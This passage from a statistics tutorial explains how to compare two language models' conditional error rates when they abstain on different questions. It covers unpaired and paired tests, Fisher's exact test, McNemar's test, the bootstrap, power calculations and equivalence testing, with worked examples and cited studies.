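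The conditional comparison is less precise because it uses 280 assertions instead of 400 questions, and because e(1 − e) is larger for rates nearer 50%.

Some software calculates z from a *pooled* rate, because the test assumes that the two true rates are equal. Here that means using a single conditional error rate of 79/280, or 28.2%, for both models. Pooling changes z from 0.91 to 0.89 for the conditional rate and from 3.70 to 3.64 for the overall rate. The unpooled version has the advantage of agreeing with the interval in the table.

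With the same flat prior for each model, a Bayesian comparison gives a probability of about 81% that A's true conditional rate is higher than B's. Bowyer and colleagues count such probabilities as a benefit of the Bayesian approach, since a p-value does not provide them. However, 81% is still weak support for claiming that B is more reliable.

### Why the overall result cannot stand in for the conditional one

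The test of the overall rates has a different null hypothesis, which is that coverage times conditional error is the same for both models. A difference in coverage alone is enough to make that false, so the finding that B made significantly fewer false statements doesn't show that the fall in conditional error from 30% to 25% is probably real.

Suppose models A and B both had a true conditional error rate of 30%, with coverage of 90% for A and 50% for B. Their overall error rates would be 27% and 15%. With 200 questions each, about 85% of such comparisons would show a significantly lower overall error rate for B, and with 2,000 questions nearly all of them would. The difference in overall error would be real, but it would come entirely from coverage, so testing more questions would not make it evidence that the models differ in reliability.

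In the example, if model A had abstained at random until its coverage matched B's, its overall error rate would have been 0.50 × 30% = 15%. So 12 of the 14.5 points could come from lower coverage. Only the other 2.5 points reflect B's lower conditional rate, and chance could easily explain them.

The two tests can also give opposite results. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" This produced 710 responses to each form. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares.

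| Rate | Complete questions | Incomplete questions | Change | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 273 / 710 = 38.5% | 245 / 710 = 34.5% | −3.9 points | −1.5 |
| Conditional error | 273 / 698 = 39.1% | 245 / 471 = 52.0% | +12.9 points | 4.4 |

When a question was missing a detail, the models' answers were wrong far more often. The overall error rate was not clearly different, and if anything was lower, because the models asked for clarification or refused on a third of the incomplete questions.

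These z-scores are rough because the same questions and models appear in both columns. Sadi and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this and found that the odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) were 4.1 times as high without the detail (95% interval 2.8 to 6.1). Their count of assertions, m, also depended heavily on grading. The raters first graded 238 clarification requests and refusals on the incomplete questions as answers, many of them as wrong answers. Reclassifying these as abstentions cut m from 709 to 471.

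### Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o

The SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues gave these two models nearly equal conditional error rates. Multiplying the published percentages by 4,326 questions gives approximate counts:

- Claude 3 Opus made about 2,613 assertions and got 1,596 wrong, or 61.1%, with a standard error of 0.95 points.
- GPT-4o made about 4,283 assertions and got 2,630 wrong, or 61.4%, with a standard error of 0.74 points.

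The conditional error rates differ by 0.3 points with a standard error of 1.2, so z is about 0.3 and the p-value about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from 2.0 points in GPT-4o's favour to 2.7 points in Opus's favour. The overall error rates, 36.9% and 60.8%, differ by 23 standard errors. The printed scores for correct answers among attempted questions are 38.8% for Opus and 38.0% for GPT-4o, which would make the conditional gap 0.8 points, still less than one standard error.

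The test can detect some differences. For GPT-4o and o1-preview, whose conditional error rates are 61.4% and 53.0%, it gives a z of 7.7.

The formula assumes separate samples, but both models answered questions from the same set. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so part of the chance error is common to both rates and cancels in the difference. Miller shows that ignoring this usually overstates the standard error, so the figure of 1.2 points is approximate and probably too large. Correcting it could not change the conclusion here. Even if the chance errors in the two rates were perfectly correlated, the standard error of the difference would be 0.95 − 0.74, or about 0.2 points, and the gap would be only about one and a half standard errors.

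Published totals rarely allow a better test, because a test that uses the shared questions needs each model's result on each question. *evalci* had only published percentages for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions, so it rebuilt lists of right and wrong answers from them and compared the lists as separate samples. It also corrected for testing all 36 pairs of models, since every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Comparing all eight SimpleQA models would involve 28 pairs and need a similar correction.

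### Fisher's exact test

The z-test has the same weakness as the usual interval when there are few assertions. Suppose model C makes 12 assertions and gets 6 wrong, while model D makes 10 and gets 1 wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Model D | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The conditional rates are 50% and 10%, and the z-test gives a p-value of 0.02, or 0.045 with a pooled rate. Either way the difference looks significant.

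*Fisher's exact test* takes the totals as given: 22 assertions, 12 of them from C and 10 from D, with 7 wrong. If the two models were equally reliable, every way of distributing the 7 errors over the 22 assertions would be equally likely. The chance that exactly k of them fall to model D is then

C(10, k) × C(12, 7 − k) / C(22, 7)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 1 this is 5.4%, and for k = 0 it is 0.5%. The common two-sided version adds up all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. At the other extreme these are k = 6 and k = 7, with 1.5% and 0.1%. The total, before rounding, is 7.4%, so the p-value is 0.074 and the difference is not significant.

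This table leaves out abstentions. If the tester replaced "right" with "not wrong" and included them, the software would still run, but it would test the overall error rate instead. The correct table has 54 wrong and 126 right answers for model A, and 25 wrong and 75 right for model B. Fisher's test on it gives a p-value of about 0.41, close to the 0.36 from the z-test.

When two models are equally reliable, Fisher's test finds a significant difference at most 5% of the time. With small samples the rate is much lower than 5%, and this strictness makes the test miss some real differences. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian comparison for this reason. For C and D, it gives a 97.3% probability that C has the higher error rate. The corresponding 95% interval for the difference would just include zero, because excluding zero would require a probability of 97.5%.

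Statisticians have not settled on one best method. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, show that no method has all the properties a user would want. Even Fisher's exact test has two two-sided versions. The first gives a p-value of 0.074 for C and D, while the second doubles the smaller one-sided p-value and gives 0.118. By default, R and SAS take the p-value from the first version and the confidence interval from the second, so one can indicate a significant difference when the other does not. Fay and Hunsberger prefer the second version because half of its p-value is a valid p-value for testing which rate is higher.

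For more power, they suggest an *unconditional* exact test, which keeps the guarantee but does not treat the total number of errors as fixed. If the guarantee isn't essential, they suggest the *mid-p* version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. Doubling the one-sided mid-p value gives 0.063 for C and D. The test has to be chosen before seeing the results, because a tester who ran all of these and reported the smallest p-value would lose the guarantee of an exact test.

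## Testing two models on the same questions

Testers usually give both models the same questions, and the two-sample test then tends to overstate the chance error in the difference. The usual remedy is a *paired comparison*, which takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Abstention complicates this because if model A answers a question and model B declines it, B has no right or wrong answer to score. Counting the declined question as "not wrong" means the test compares overall error rates, and dropping the question discards one of A's answers.

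Suppose models A and B had answered the same 200 questions instead of separate sets, with the same totals as before:

| | B right | B wrong | B declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 70 | 3 | 53 | 126 |
| A wrong | 4 | 20 | 30 | 54 |
| A declined | 1 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 | 200 |

The conditional error rates are still 54/180 = 30% for A and 25/100 = 25% for B. Of the 200 questions, both models answered 97, A alone answered 83, B alone answered 3, and neither answered 17.

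### A paired standard error for the two rates

The chance error in a conditional rate is a sum of contributions, one from each question. The paired method subtracts B's contribution from A's on every question before squaring anything. W is 1 for a false assertion and 0 otherwise, S is 1 for any assertion and 0 for an abstention, e is the model's conditional error rate and s is its coverage. For each question the tester computes

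d = (W_A − e_A·S_A)/s_A − (W_B − e_B·S_B)/s_B

and then, over all N questions,

standard error of the difference = √(sum of d²) / N

If a model declines a question, its W and S are both zero, so its half of the formula is zero. The other model's half still counts, so the method keeps the 83 questions that only A answered.

In the example, a wrong answer from A contributes (1 − 0.30)/0.90 = 0.78 and a right one −0.30/0.90 = −0.33. For B the values are (1 − 0.25)/0.50 = 1.50 and −0.25/0.50 = −0.50. The nine possible outcomes give:

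| A | B | Questions | d | Questions × d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | 0.17 | 1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | −1.83 | 10.1 |
| Right | Declined | 53 | −0.33 | 5.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 1.28 | 6.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | −0.72 | 10.4 |
| Wrong | Declined | 30 | 0.78 | 18.1 |
| Declined | Right | 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Declined | Wrong | 2 | −1.50 | 4.5 |
| Declined | Declined | 17 | 0 | 0 |

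The last column adds up to 57.8. The square root of that sum is 7.60, and dividing it by 200 gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points. The 5-point gap is 1.3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.19 and a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.4 points. The unpaired test gave a standard error of 5.5 points, so pairing makes the interval about a third narrower, but it still includes zero.

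The three questions that A got right and B got wrong account for more than a sixth of the total, so a tester should check the grades on such questions by hand.

### How much the overlap helps

Multiplying out the squares shows where the gain comes from:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × covariance

covariance = sum of (W_A − e_A)(W_B − e_B) / (m_A × m_B)

The sum includes only the questions that both models answered, and m_A and m_B are the models' total numbers of assertions. In the example, the 20 questions that both got wrong add 10.5 to the sum, the 70 that both got right add 5.25, and the 7 that only one got right subtract about 1.4. Dividing the total of 14.4 by 180 × 100 gives a covariance of 8.0 squared points. So SE² is 11.7 + 18.8 − 16.0 = 14.4 squared points, and SE is again 3.8 points.

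If the two models answered none of the same questions, the covariance would be zero and the paired and unpaired standard errors would be equal. Pairing reduces the standard error most when the models answer many of the same questions and get the same ones wrong.

The published formula for accuracy scores has the same structure. Miller calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends reporting the correlation between two models' scores along with the difference and its standard error. In the example the correlation between the two chance errors is 0.54, and pairing cuts the variance by 53%. To match that precision with separate samples, the tester would need about 420 questions for each model. (Miller's own worked example, with a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, prints a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half.)

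The two models' totals aren't enough to calculate any of this. With 126 right, 54 wrong and 20 declined for A, and 75, 25 and 100 for B, the standard error could be as low as 3.1 points if the models agreed on every question that B answered, or as high as 6.9 if they disagreed as often as the totals allow. For others to test a difference, a developer has to publish the result for each question, or at least the nine counts.

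### The bootstrap version

The bootstrap reaches nearly the same answer without the algebra:

1. Make a list with one row per question, holding both models' outcomes (right, wrong or declined).
2. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement, so that some questions appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. In the drawn rows, divide A's wrong answers by A's assertions, and do the same for B.
4. Subtract B's rate from A's and store the difference.
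5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 some 10,000 times.

The standard deviation of the stored differences is the standard error, and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% interval. For this table, both should be close to the formula's results.

Each draw has to take whole questions, because drawing separately from A's 180 assertions and B's 100 would lose the pairing between the models and give the unpaired standard error again. The assertions also have to be recounted in step 3 of every draw.

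Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. It is reasonable to use it for a difference between two ratios with overlapping denominators, at least as a check on a hand-written formula. Ready-made functions can test the wrong quantity. The paired tests in *evalci* work on the average difference between two scores per question, so if a tester scores wrong answers as 1 and everything else as 0, the result is a correct test of the overall error rate, not the conditional error rate.

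*evalci* also includes a permutation test, which swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions and checks how often the swapped data produce a gap as large as the real one. A tester could adapt this by swapping whole outcomes and recomputing both ratios. But the test's null hypothesis is that the models are interchangeable on each question, which includes declining equally often. Models with 90% and 50% coverage don't decline equally often, so a small p-value would not show that their conditional error rates differ.

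### McNemar's test and the 97 shared questions

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong results. It uses only the *discordant* questions, which one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each discordant question is equally likely to favour either one.

On the 97 questions that both models answered, A alone was wrong on 4 and B alone on 3. The test compares this split with seven fair coin tosses, which can't split more evenly than 4–3, so the exact p-value is 1. *evalci* uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant questions (those only one model got wrong) and an approximation otherwise. With only 7, the test has little chance of detecting a difference. A 6–1 split would give a p-value of 0.125, and only a 7–0 split would give one below 0.05.

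The more serious limit is that McNemar's test only tests for a difference between the models' error rates on the questions both answered, which are 24/97 = 24.7% for A and 23/97 = 23.7% for B. It leaves out the 83 questions that only A answered, which account for 30 of A's 54 errors.

Keeping the declined questions in the test does not solve this, because the tester has to count them as something:

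| Declined questions | Only A fails | Only B fails | p-value | Rate compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not wrong | 34 | 5 | 0.000002 | Overall error rate |
| Count as failures | 5 | 56 | below 0.000001 | Accuracy |
| Left out | 4 | 3 | 1 | Error rate on the shared questions |

On the same 200 questions, B looks far better, far worse or no different, depending on the test. All three tests are valid for the rate in the last column, but none tests the conditional error rate.

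A larger sample would make the mismatch easier to see. With 2,000 questions in the same proportions, the 5-point gap in conditional error would have a standard error of 1.2 points and be clearly significant. But McNemar's test on the shared questions, with 40 discordant questions in one direction and 30 in the other, would give a p-value of about 0.28.

### Where the 5 points come from

The shared questions are still worth examining, because they help explain the gap. A was wrong on 24 of the 97 questions that both models answered (24.7%), but on 30 of the 83 that only A answered (36.1%). The gap between the conditional rates splits into three parts:

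| Source | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A's answers to questions that B declined | 30.0% − 24.7% | +5.3 |
| Difference on the shared questions | 24.7% − 23.7% | +1.0 |
| B's answers to questions that A declined | 23.7% − 25.0% | −1.3 |
| Total | 30.0% − 25.0% | +5.0 |

Nearly all of B's advantage comes from declining questions that A answered, and A got those wrong more often than the rest. When both models answered a question, they were about equally reliable. Targeted abstention would produce this pattern, although the table cannot show how B would have answered the questions it declined.

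Even this explanation is uncertain. The set of 83 questions and the set of 97 don't overlap, so the ordinary two-sample test applies to A's error rates on them. The difference of 11.4 points has a standard error of 6.9 points and a p-value of about 0.10.

A reader who uses only one of the models needs that model's conditional error rate, and benefits from B's selectivity if that model is B. The error rates on the shared questions matter when a reader has an answer from each model to the same question and wants to know which to believe.

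However, because A answers nearly everything, the shared questions are largely determined by which ones B answers, so they are not a neutral test of ability. In the earlier risk–coverage example, A's 110 most confident answers contained 20 errors (18%), compared with an error rate of 24.7% on the questions it shares with B. A comparison at equal coverage uses each model's own most confident answers, so it can rank the models differently from a comparison on shared questions.

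### The same problem in medical statistics

Medical researchers often compare two diagnostic tests by giving both to the same patients. The *positive predictive value* of a test is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. A positive result is like a model's assertion, which is right if the patient has the disease, so the conditional error rate corresponds to one minus the positive predictive value. The two tests give positive results for different but overlapping sets of patients, just as two models answer different but overlapping sets of questions.

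Günther, Bakke and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of predictive values from two diagnostic tests in large samples*, distinguished this problem from the one McNemar's test solves. McNemar's test suits *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients whom a test detects, because both tests' sensitivities are calculated over the same ill patients. Moskowitz and Pepe (2006), in *Comparing the predictive values of diagnostic tests*, observed that methods for comparing predictive values were much less developed than those for sensitivity.

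Two diagnostic tests can detect different shares of ill patients even when their positive results are about equally trustworthy. *Compbdt* (Roldán-Nofuentes, 2020) reanalyses data from 871 patients who had an exercise test, gave a history of chest pain, and then had an angiography to establish whether they had coronary artery disease. Chest pain detected 91.1% of the ill patients and the exercise test 82.6%, a highly significant difference by McNemar's test. But 88.1% of the 570 patients with a positive exercise test had the disease, compared with 89.4% of the 620 with chest pain (p = 0.37). Treating the two groups of positive patients as separate samples would have given a p-value of about 0.48.

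Three tests for comparing predictive values appear in this literature, and all of them carry over to language models with small changes.

Leisenring, Alonzo and Pepe (2000), in *Comparisons of Predictive Values of Binary Medical Diagnostic Tests for Paired Designs*, compare predictive values with a regression. Every positive result becomes one row of data, so a patient who is positive on both tests has two rows and a patient who is negative on both has none. The regression uses which test was positive to predict whether the patient has the disease. If the two predictive values are equal, knowing which test was positive does not help the prediction. To allow for patients with two rows, the statistical test adds up each patient's contributions and then squares the sum. For models A and B, the data would have 280 rows from 183 questions.

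Moskowitz and Pepe compare the two predictive values by their ratio instead of their difference. In the example, 70% of A's assertions and 75% of B's are right, which gives a ratio of 0.93 with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.03. For the error rates, the same method gives a ratio of 1.20 with an interval from 0.90 to 1.60. A ratio is often easier to interpret when errors are rare. If one model is wrong on 1% of its assertions and another on 2%, the second makes twice as many errors per claim, even though a difference of one percentage point sounds trivial.

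Kosinski (2012), in *A weighted generalized score statistic for comparison of predictive values*, also tests the difference. In the formula that Roldán-Nofuentes gives for it, the variance is

SE² = ( ē(1 − ē) − 2C ) × ( 1/m_A + 1/m_B )

Here ē is the pooled rate, which is 79/280 = 28.2% in the example. C is the sum of (W_A − ē)(W_B − ē) over the questions both models answered, divided by the total number of assertions. Multiplying this out gives the paired variance from the start of this section, with one pooled rate instead of two separate ones. Roldán-Nofuentes prefers Kosinski's test because it has performed better than Leisenring and colleagues' test on both false positives and power.

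Kosinski's original version of C has no terms for questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. In a medical study, a patient either has the disease or does not, so two positive results for that patient are both right or both wrong. Two language models can give different answers to the same question, and in the example one was right and the other wrong on 7 of the 97 shared questions. Roldán-Nofuentes's program accepts only the eight counts that a medical study can produce, so it cannot include those 7 questions, but the sum for C above does. The regression test needs no change because its general formula also covers cases in which the truth differs between a subject's two results, as Günther and colleagues point out.

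| Test, applied to models A and B | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test, ignoring the pairing | 5 points, SE 5.5 | 0.36 |
| Paired standard error | 5 points, SE 3.8 | 0.19 |
| Leisenring and colleagues, general formula | z = 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Kosinski, with the 7 questions included | 5 points, SE 3.9 | 0.20 |
| Moskowitz and Pepe, ratio of shares right | 0.93 | 0.18 |

The four paired methods agree closely, as they did on the coronary data, where all three published tests gave a p-value of 0.37. Using a paired method matters much more than which one is used.

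The paired standard error and the regression test can give different results when a model makes few assertions. Günther and colleagues simulated studies of two diagnostic tests with equal predictive values, so a statistical test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of studies. With 100 patients and about 17 positive results per diagnostic test, the equivalent of the paired standard error found a difference in 6.5% to 6.7% of studies, and the regression test in 5.8%. With 500 patients, the paired standard error found one in 5.5% to 5.8%. A version that estimates the variance by assuming the predictive values are equal stayed between 4.8% and 5.7% throughout, but it needs an optimisation program. A tester with fewer than about 20 assertions from either model should therefore be cautious about a p-value just under 0.05.

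Working from totals alone can produce an interval that the data don't support. The University of Virginia Library's online tutorial *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Binary Diagnostic Tests* (2022) applies the ratio test to two predictors of lung infection in 11,960 patients with cystic fibrosis. The tutorial has only each predictor's totals, so its code builds the patient records by listing the positive results first for both predictors. As a result, all 308 patients who were positive on the rarer predictor are also positive on the more common one, an overlap that can't be inferred from the totals. The code reports a ratio of 1.22 with an interval from 1.11 to 1.33, but the width of the interval depends on this invented overlap.

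### Repeated runs and several claims per answer

Testers often run each model several times on every question, but the repeated answers do not increase the number of questions tested. Suppose each model gave the same results in all five runs of the 200 questions. Treating the 1,000 rows as independent would cut the standard error from 3.8 to 1.7 points and the p-value from 0.19 to 0.003, although the four added runs contain no new information.

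The paired formula works for repeated runs if, across all runs, W is the number of false assertions a model made on a question and S is the total number of assertions it made on that question, with s the average of S per question. The tester still computes one d for each question and divides by the number of questions. In the example with five identical runs, this correctly gives 3.8 points again.

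For ordinary scores, Miller advises averaging the runs for each question and treating the averages as the data. For a conditional rate, the tester has to total W and S separately across all questions and runs, then divide. Suppose a model is given two questions five times each. It answers the first every time and is wrong once, and it answers the second only once and is wrong. Its conditional error rate is 2/6 = 33%. Averaging the two questions' rates, 20% and 100%, would give 60%. A question that the model never answered would have no rate to average.

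Repeated runs help when a model's answers vary, but they don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of its average score by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller warns against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and, for a conditional rate, could also change how often the model abstains.

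Long answers with several claims fit the same formula. S is then the number of claims a model made in response to one prompt, and s is the average number per prompt. Suppose A averages 6 claims per prompt and B averages 3, with the same conditional rates of 30% and 25%. On one prompt, A makes 8 claims and gets 3 wrong, and B makes 4 and gets 1 wrong. Then

d = (3 − 0.30 × 8)/6 − (1 − 0.25 × 4)/3 = 0.10

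If the prompts come in groups, the tester adds up d within each group before squaring, as with a single rate. Miller gives the corresponding *clustered* standard error for paired accuracy scores. In the bootstrap, the tester draws whole groups instead of single questions and includes every run, claim and rewording from both models for each group drawn.

The reliability of the standard error depends on the number of independent groups, which may be small. A test with 2,000 claims from 40 conversations has only 40 independent groups, so its standard error is a rough estimate.

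### Work since 2024

Language-model testers mostly trace the advice to pair and cluster to Miller's 2024 paper. Kaplan cites two later studies that measured how much this advice matters. Wang (2025) measured how much noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from the model's answers, and found that pairing can make a test several times as powerful. According to Messing (2026), the standard errors in typical evaluations are too small by 40% to 60%.

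Kaplan adds a way to check the error bars. Each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two samples was zero. Kaplan then computed 95% intervals by resampling whole questions 10,000 times, keeping all six rewordings of each question together. The intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases on one set of questions, 1 of 40 on a second and none of 40 on a third. A tester can run the same check on a conditional error rate by comparing a model with itself. If the intervals exclude zero much more often than 1 time in 20, the analysis has probably treated related answers as independent.

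*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to more than two models. In a simulation with four equally accurate models, testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies each p-value by the number of pairs tested, reduced this to 4%. When six small open models answered 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

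Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed model, a regression that can include a difficulty term for every question. The first version had terms only for the 14 subjects and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two language models, close to the unpaired figure. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30 points, near the 1.28 from the paired test.

That regression assumes a score from every model on every question, an assumption that fails when models abstain. If a tester entered the declined questions as missing values, the regression's adjustment for question difficulty would remove much of what B gains by declining hard questions. The estimate would move from the 5-point gap in conditional error towards the 1-point gap on the shared questions. For several models that abstain, it is safer to compute the paired difference in conditional rates for each pair of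 models and then correct the p-values.

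## Planning the sample and reading a result that is not significant

With only 200 questions, the paired comparison of models A and B had little chance of showing which model makes more reliable claims. The *power* of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true difference has a stated size. If B's conditional error rate is truly 5 points lower than A's, a paired test with a standard error of 3.8 points has a power of about 26%, so it would miss the difference about three times in four. Testers usually aim for a power of 80% and can calculate beforehand how many assertions they need to reach it.

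### How many assertions a test needs

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true difference therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Inserting the standard error for two separate samples of equal size and solving for that size gives

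assertions per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( e_A(1 − e_A) + e_B(1 − e_B) ) / (e_A − e_B)²

The formula counts assertions, so the tester has to divide by coverage to get the number of questions.

| True conditional error rates | Assertions per model | Questions at 90% coverage | Questions at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | 1,530 | 1,700 | 3,800 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 1,390 | 3,100 |
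| 5% and 4% | 6,700 | 7,500 | 16,900 |

Detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes more than four times as many assertions as detecting a fall from 60% to 55%. The gap is a fifth as wide, which multiplies the required sample by 25, and rates near zero vary less, which offsets only part of that increase.

Medical researchers make the same adjustment when a study needs a certain number of ill patients. *Accuracy and precision of dried urine spot method*, a study of a test for a parasitic worm infection, needed 164 infected children. The researchers expected 66.1% of the children to be infected, so they planned a sample of 249.

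Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. If two models each answer 40% of 1,000 questions, each makes only 400 assertions, and with error rates near 60% the test reliably detects only gaps of about 10 points or more. Denominators can be much smaller. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents disclose private information, two were only 14 and 10 runs, and the paper warns against reading the results as precise estimates.

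When the two models differ in coverage, each variance has to be divided by its own model's coverage:

questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( e_A(1 − e_A)/c_A + e_B(1 − e_B)/c_B ) / (e_A − e_B)²

For model A (30% error, 90% coverage) and model B (25% error, 50% coverage), this gives about 1,910 questions for each model. B accounts for more than 60% of the variance because it abstains on half the questions.

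A tester who doesn't know the coverage can run a few hundred questions and count the abstentions before grading any answers. The tester can then safely add questions, because coverage alone does not show which model has the lower conditional error rate.

### What pairing saves

If both models answer the same questions, the tester can take the variance from a pilot test. With d as the paired contribution of each question, v as the average of d², and δ as the smallest gap worth detecting,

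questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

In the 200-question example, v is 57.8/200 = 0.289. Detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 910 shared questions, compared with two separate sets of 1,910 each.

Solving the same formula for δ gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gap that a test of a given size detects with 80% power. For the paired test of A and B, it is about 10.6 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes this calculation for methods that choose which frames of a video to show a model. With 200 questions, the minimum detectable effect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, whereas the gains reported in that literature are only 1 to 5 points. With 900 questions, it fell to between 4.1 and 4.5 points.

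An underpowered test can also mislead when its result is significant. In the 200-question test, the measured gap must be at least 7.4 points to be significant. If B's true advantage is 5 points, any significant result in B's favour overstates that advantage by about half or more.

Repeated runs can also lower the minimum detectable effect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once cuts it from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

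Small pilots are a weak basis for these calculations. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a hospital study of diagnosis, used a 30-case pilot to calculate that it needed at least 156 cases. It assumed that one model was 18 points more accurate than another. But the gap in the pilot was 10 points, because one model was right on 7 cases that the other got wrong, and the other was right on 4 that the first got wrong. With the study's correction for six comparisons, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 440 cases.

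### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A result that is not significant can mean that the models are equally reliable or that the test was too small to detect the difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant p-value is an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how stored memories differ between language models, carefully words a result that is not significant. It measured an effect of 0.009 on its main score, but with 172 cases the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. The paper concludes that the result is at least as consistent with an effect too small to detect as with no effect. It estimates that detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases.

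The confidence interval shows the range of differences that are compatible with the data. For A and B, the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 12.4 points, so reporting "no difference" ignores the possibility that B's claims are false 12 points less often.

### Testing for equivalence

No statistical test can show that two rates are exactly equal. An *equivalence test* can show that they differ by less than a margin, which the tester fixes in advance as the smallest difference that matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST). With m as the margin, the tests try to reject two claims:

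- The true difference is −m or lower.
- The true difference is +m or higher.

If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, the data support equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the estimated difference, lies between −m and +m. A 90% interval is enough because the true difference cannot be both below −m and above +m, so the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is at most 5%.

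| Comparison | Difference | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B, 200 shared questions | 5.0 points | −1.3 to 11.3 | 5 points | No |
| Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on SimpleQA | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.3 | 3 points | Yes |

The comparison of A and B shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The interval extends 6.3 points to either side of the measured difference, so the comparison could not have shown equivalence within 5 points even if the measured rates had been identical.

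For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, the interval supports the claim that their conditional error rates differ by less than 3 points, but not that they differ by less than 2. The interval is probably too wide, because it treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. The 3-point margin is only an illustration. A tester who chose the margin after seeing the interval could make almost any comparison pass.

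The choice of margin can change the result of an equivalence test. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared several designs for routing text through a language model. With a margin of 0.02 on its measure of prediction error, 5 of 10 pairs of designs were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03 all 10 were.

The margin should depend on what a difference would mean in use. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 9 mm margin on a 100 mm scale for back pain, chosen because patients say they feel slightly better after a change of that size. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a margin of 5 points for comparing eight top-scoring models because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points away. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. For conditional error rates, the margin has to suit the size of the rates. A 5-point margin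 may be reasonable near 60%, but it could treat rates of 1% and 5% as equivalent even though one model is wrong five times as often.

A difference can be both statistically significant and too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) gave 12 models matching puzzles in English and Korean. Four of the models did significantly better in one language, by at most 4.8 points. All 12 passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

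### Sample sizes for equivalence

Showing equivalence usually takes at least as many assertions as finding a difference of the same size. If both models have a true conditional error rate e,

assertions per model = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2e(1 − e) / m²

For two models with a 60% error rate, this gives about 1,640 assertions per model for a margin of 5 points and 4,570 for a margin of 3. The requirement grows if their true error rates differ slightly. With a true difference of 2 points and a margin of 5, each model needs about 3,300 assertions, because the true difference is only 3 points from the edge of the margin.

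*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applied equivalence testing to compressed models, which developers often describe as nearly as good as the originals. Of 16 such claims in papers, model descriptions and software documentation, none stated a numerical margin in advance or included the question-level results needed to check the claim.

Singh also used 1,000 mathematics questions to compare two methods of compressing the same model. The two compressed versions differed in accuracy by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, Singh's formula requires 2,730 questions to show that the versions are equivalent within 2 points.

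That figure is probably too low. Two equally good models can fail the equivalence test at either end of the margin, so 80% power allows a 10% chance of failure at each end, which gives the 1.28 in the formula above. Singh uses 0.84, which allows 20% at each end and gives only 60% power. With 1.28, the comparison needs about 3,800 questions. The correction strengthens Singh's point that published tests are too small to support claims of equivalence.

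Two models with equivalent error rates can still get different questions right. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and in 145 of them the two had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those, they got different questions right.

### Comparing many models

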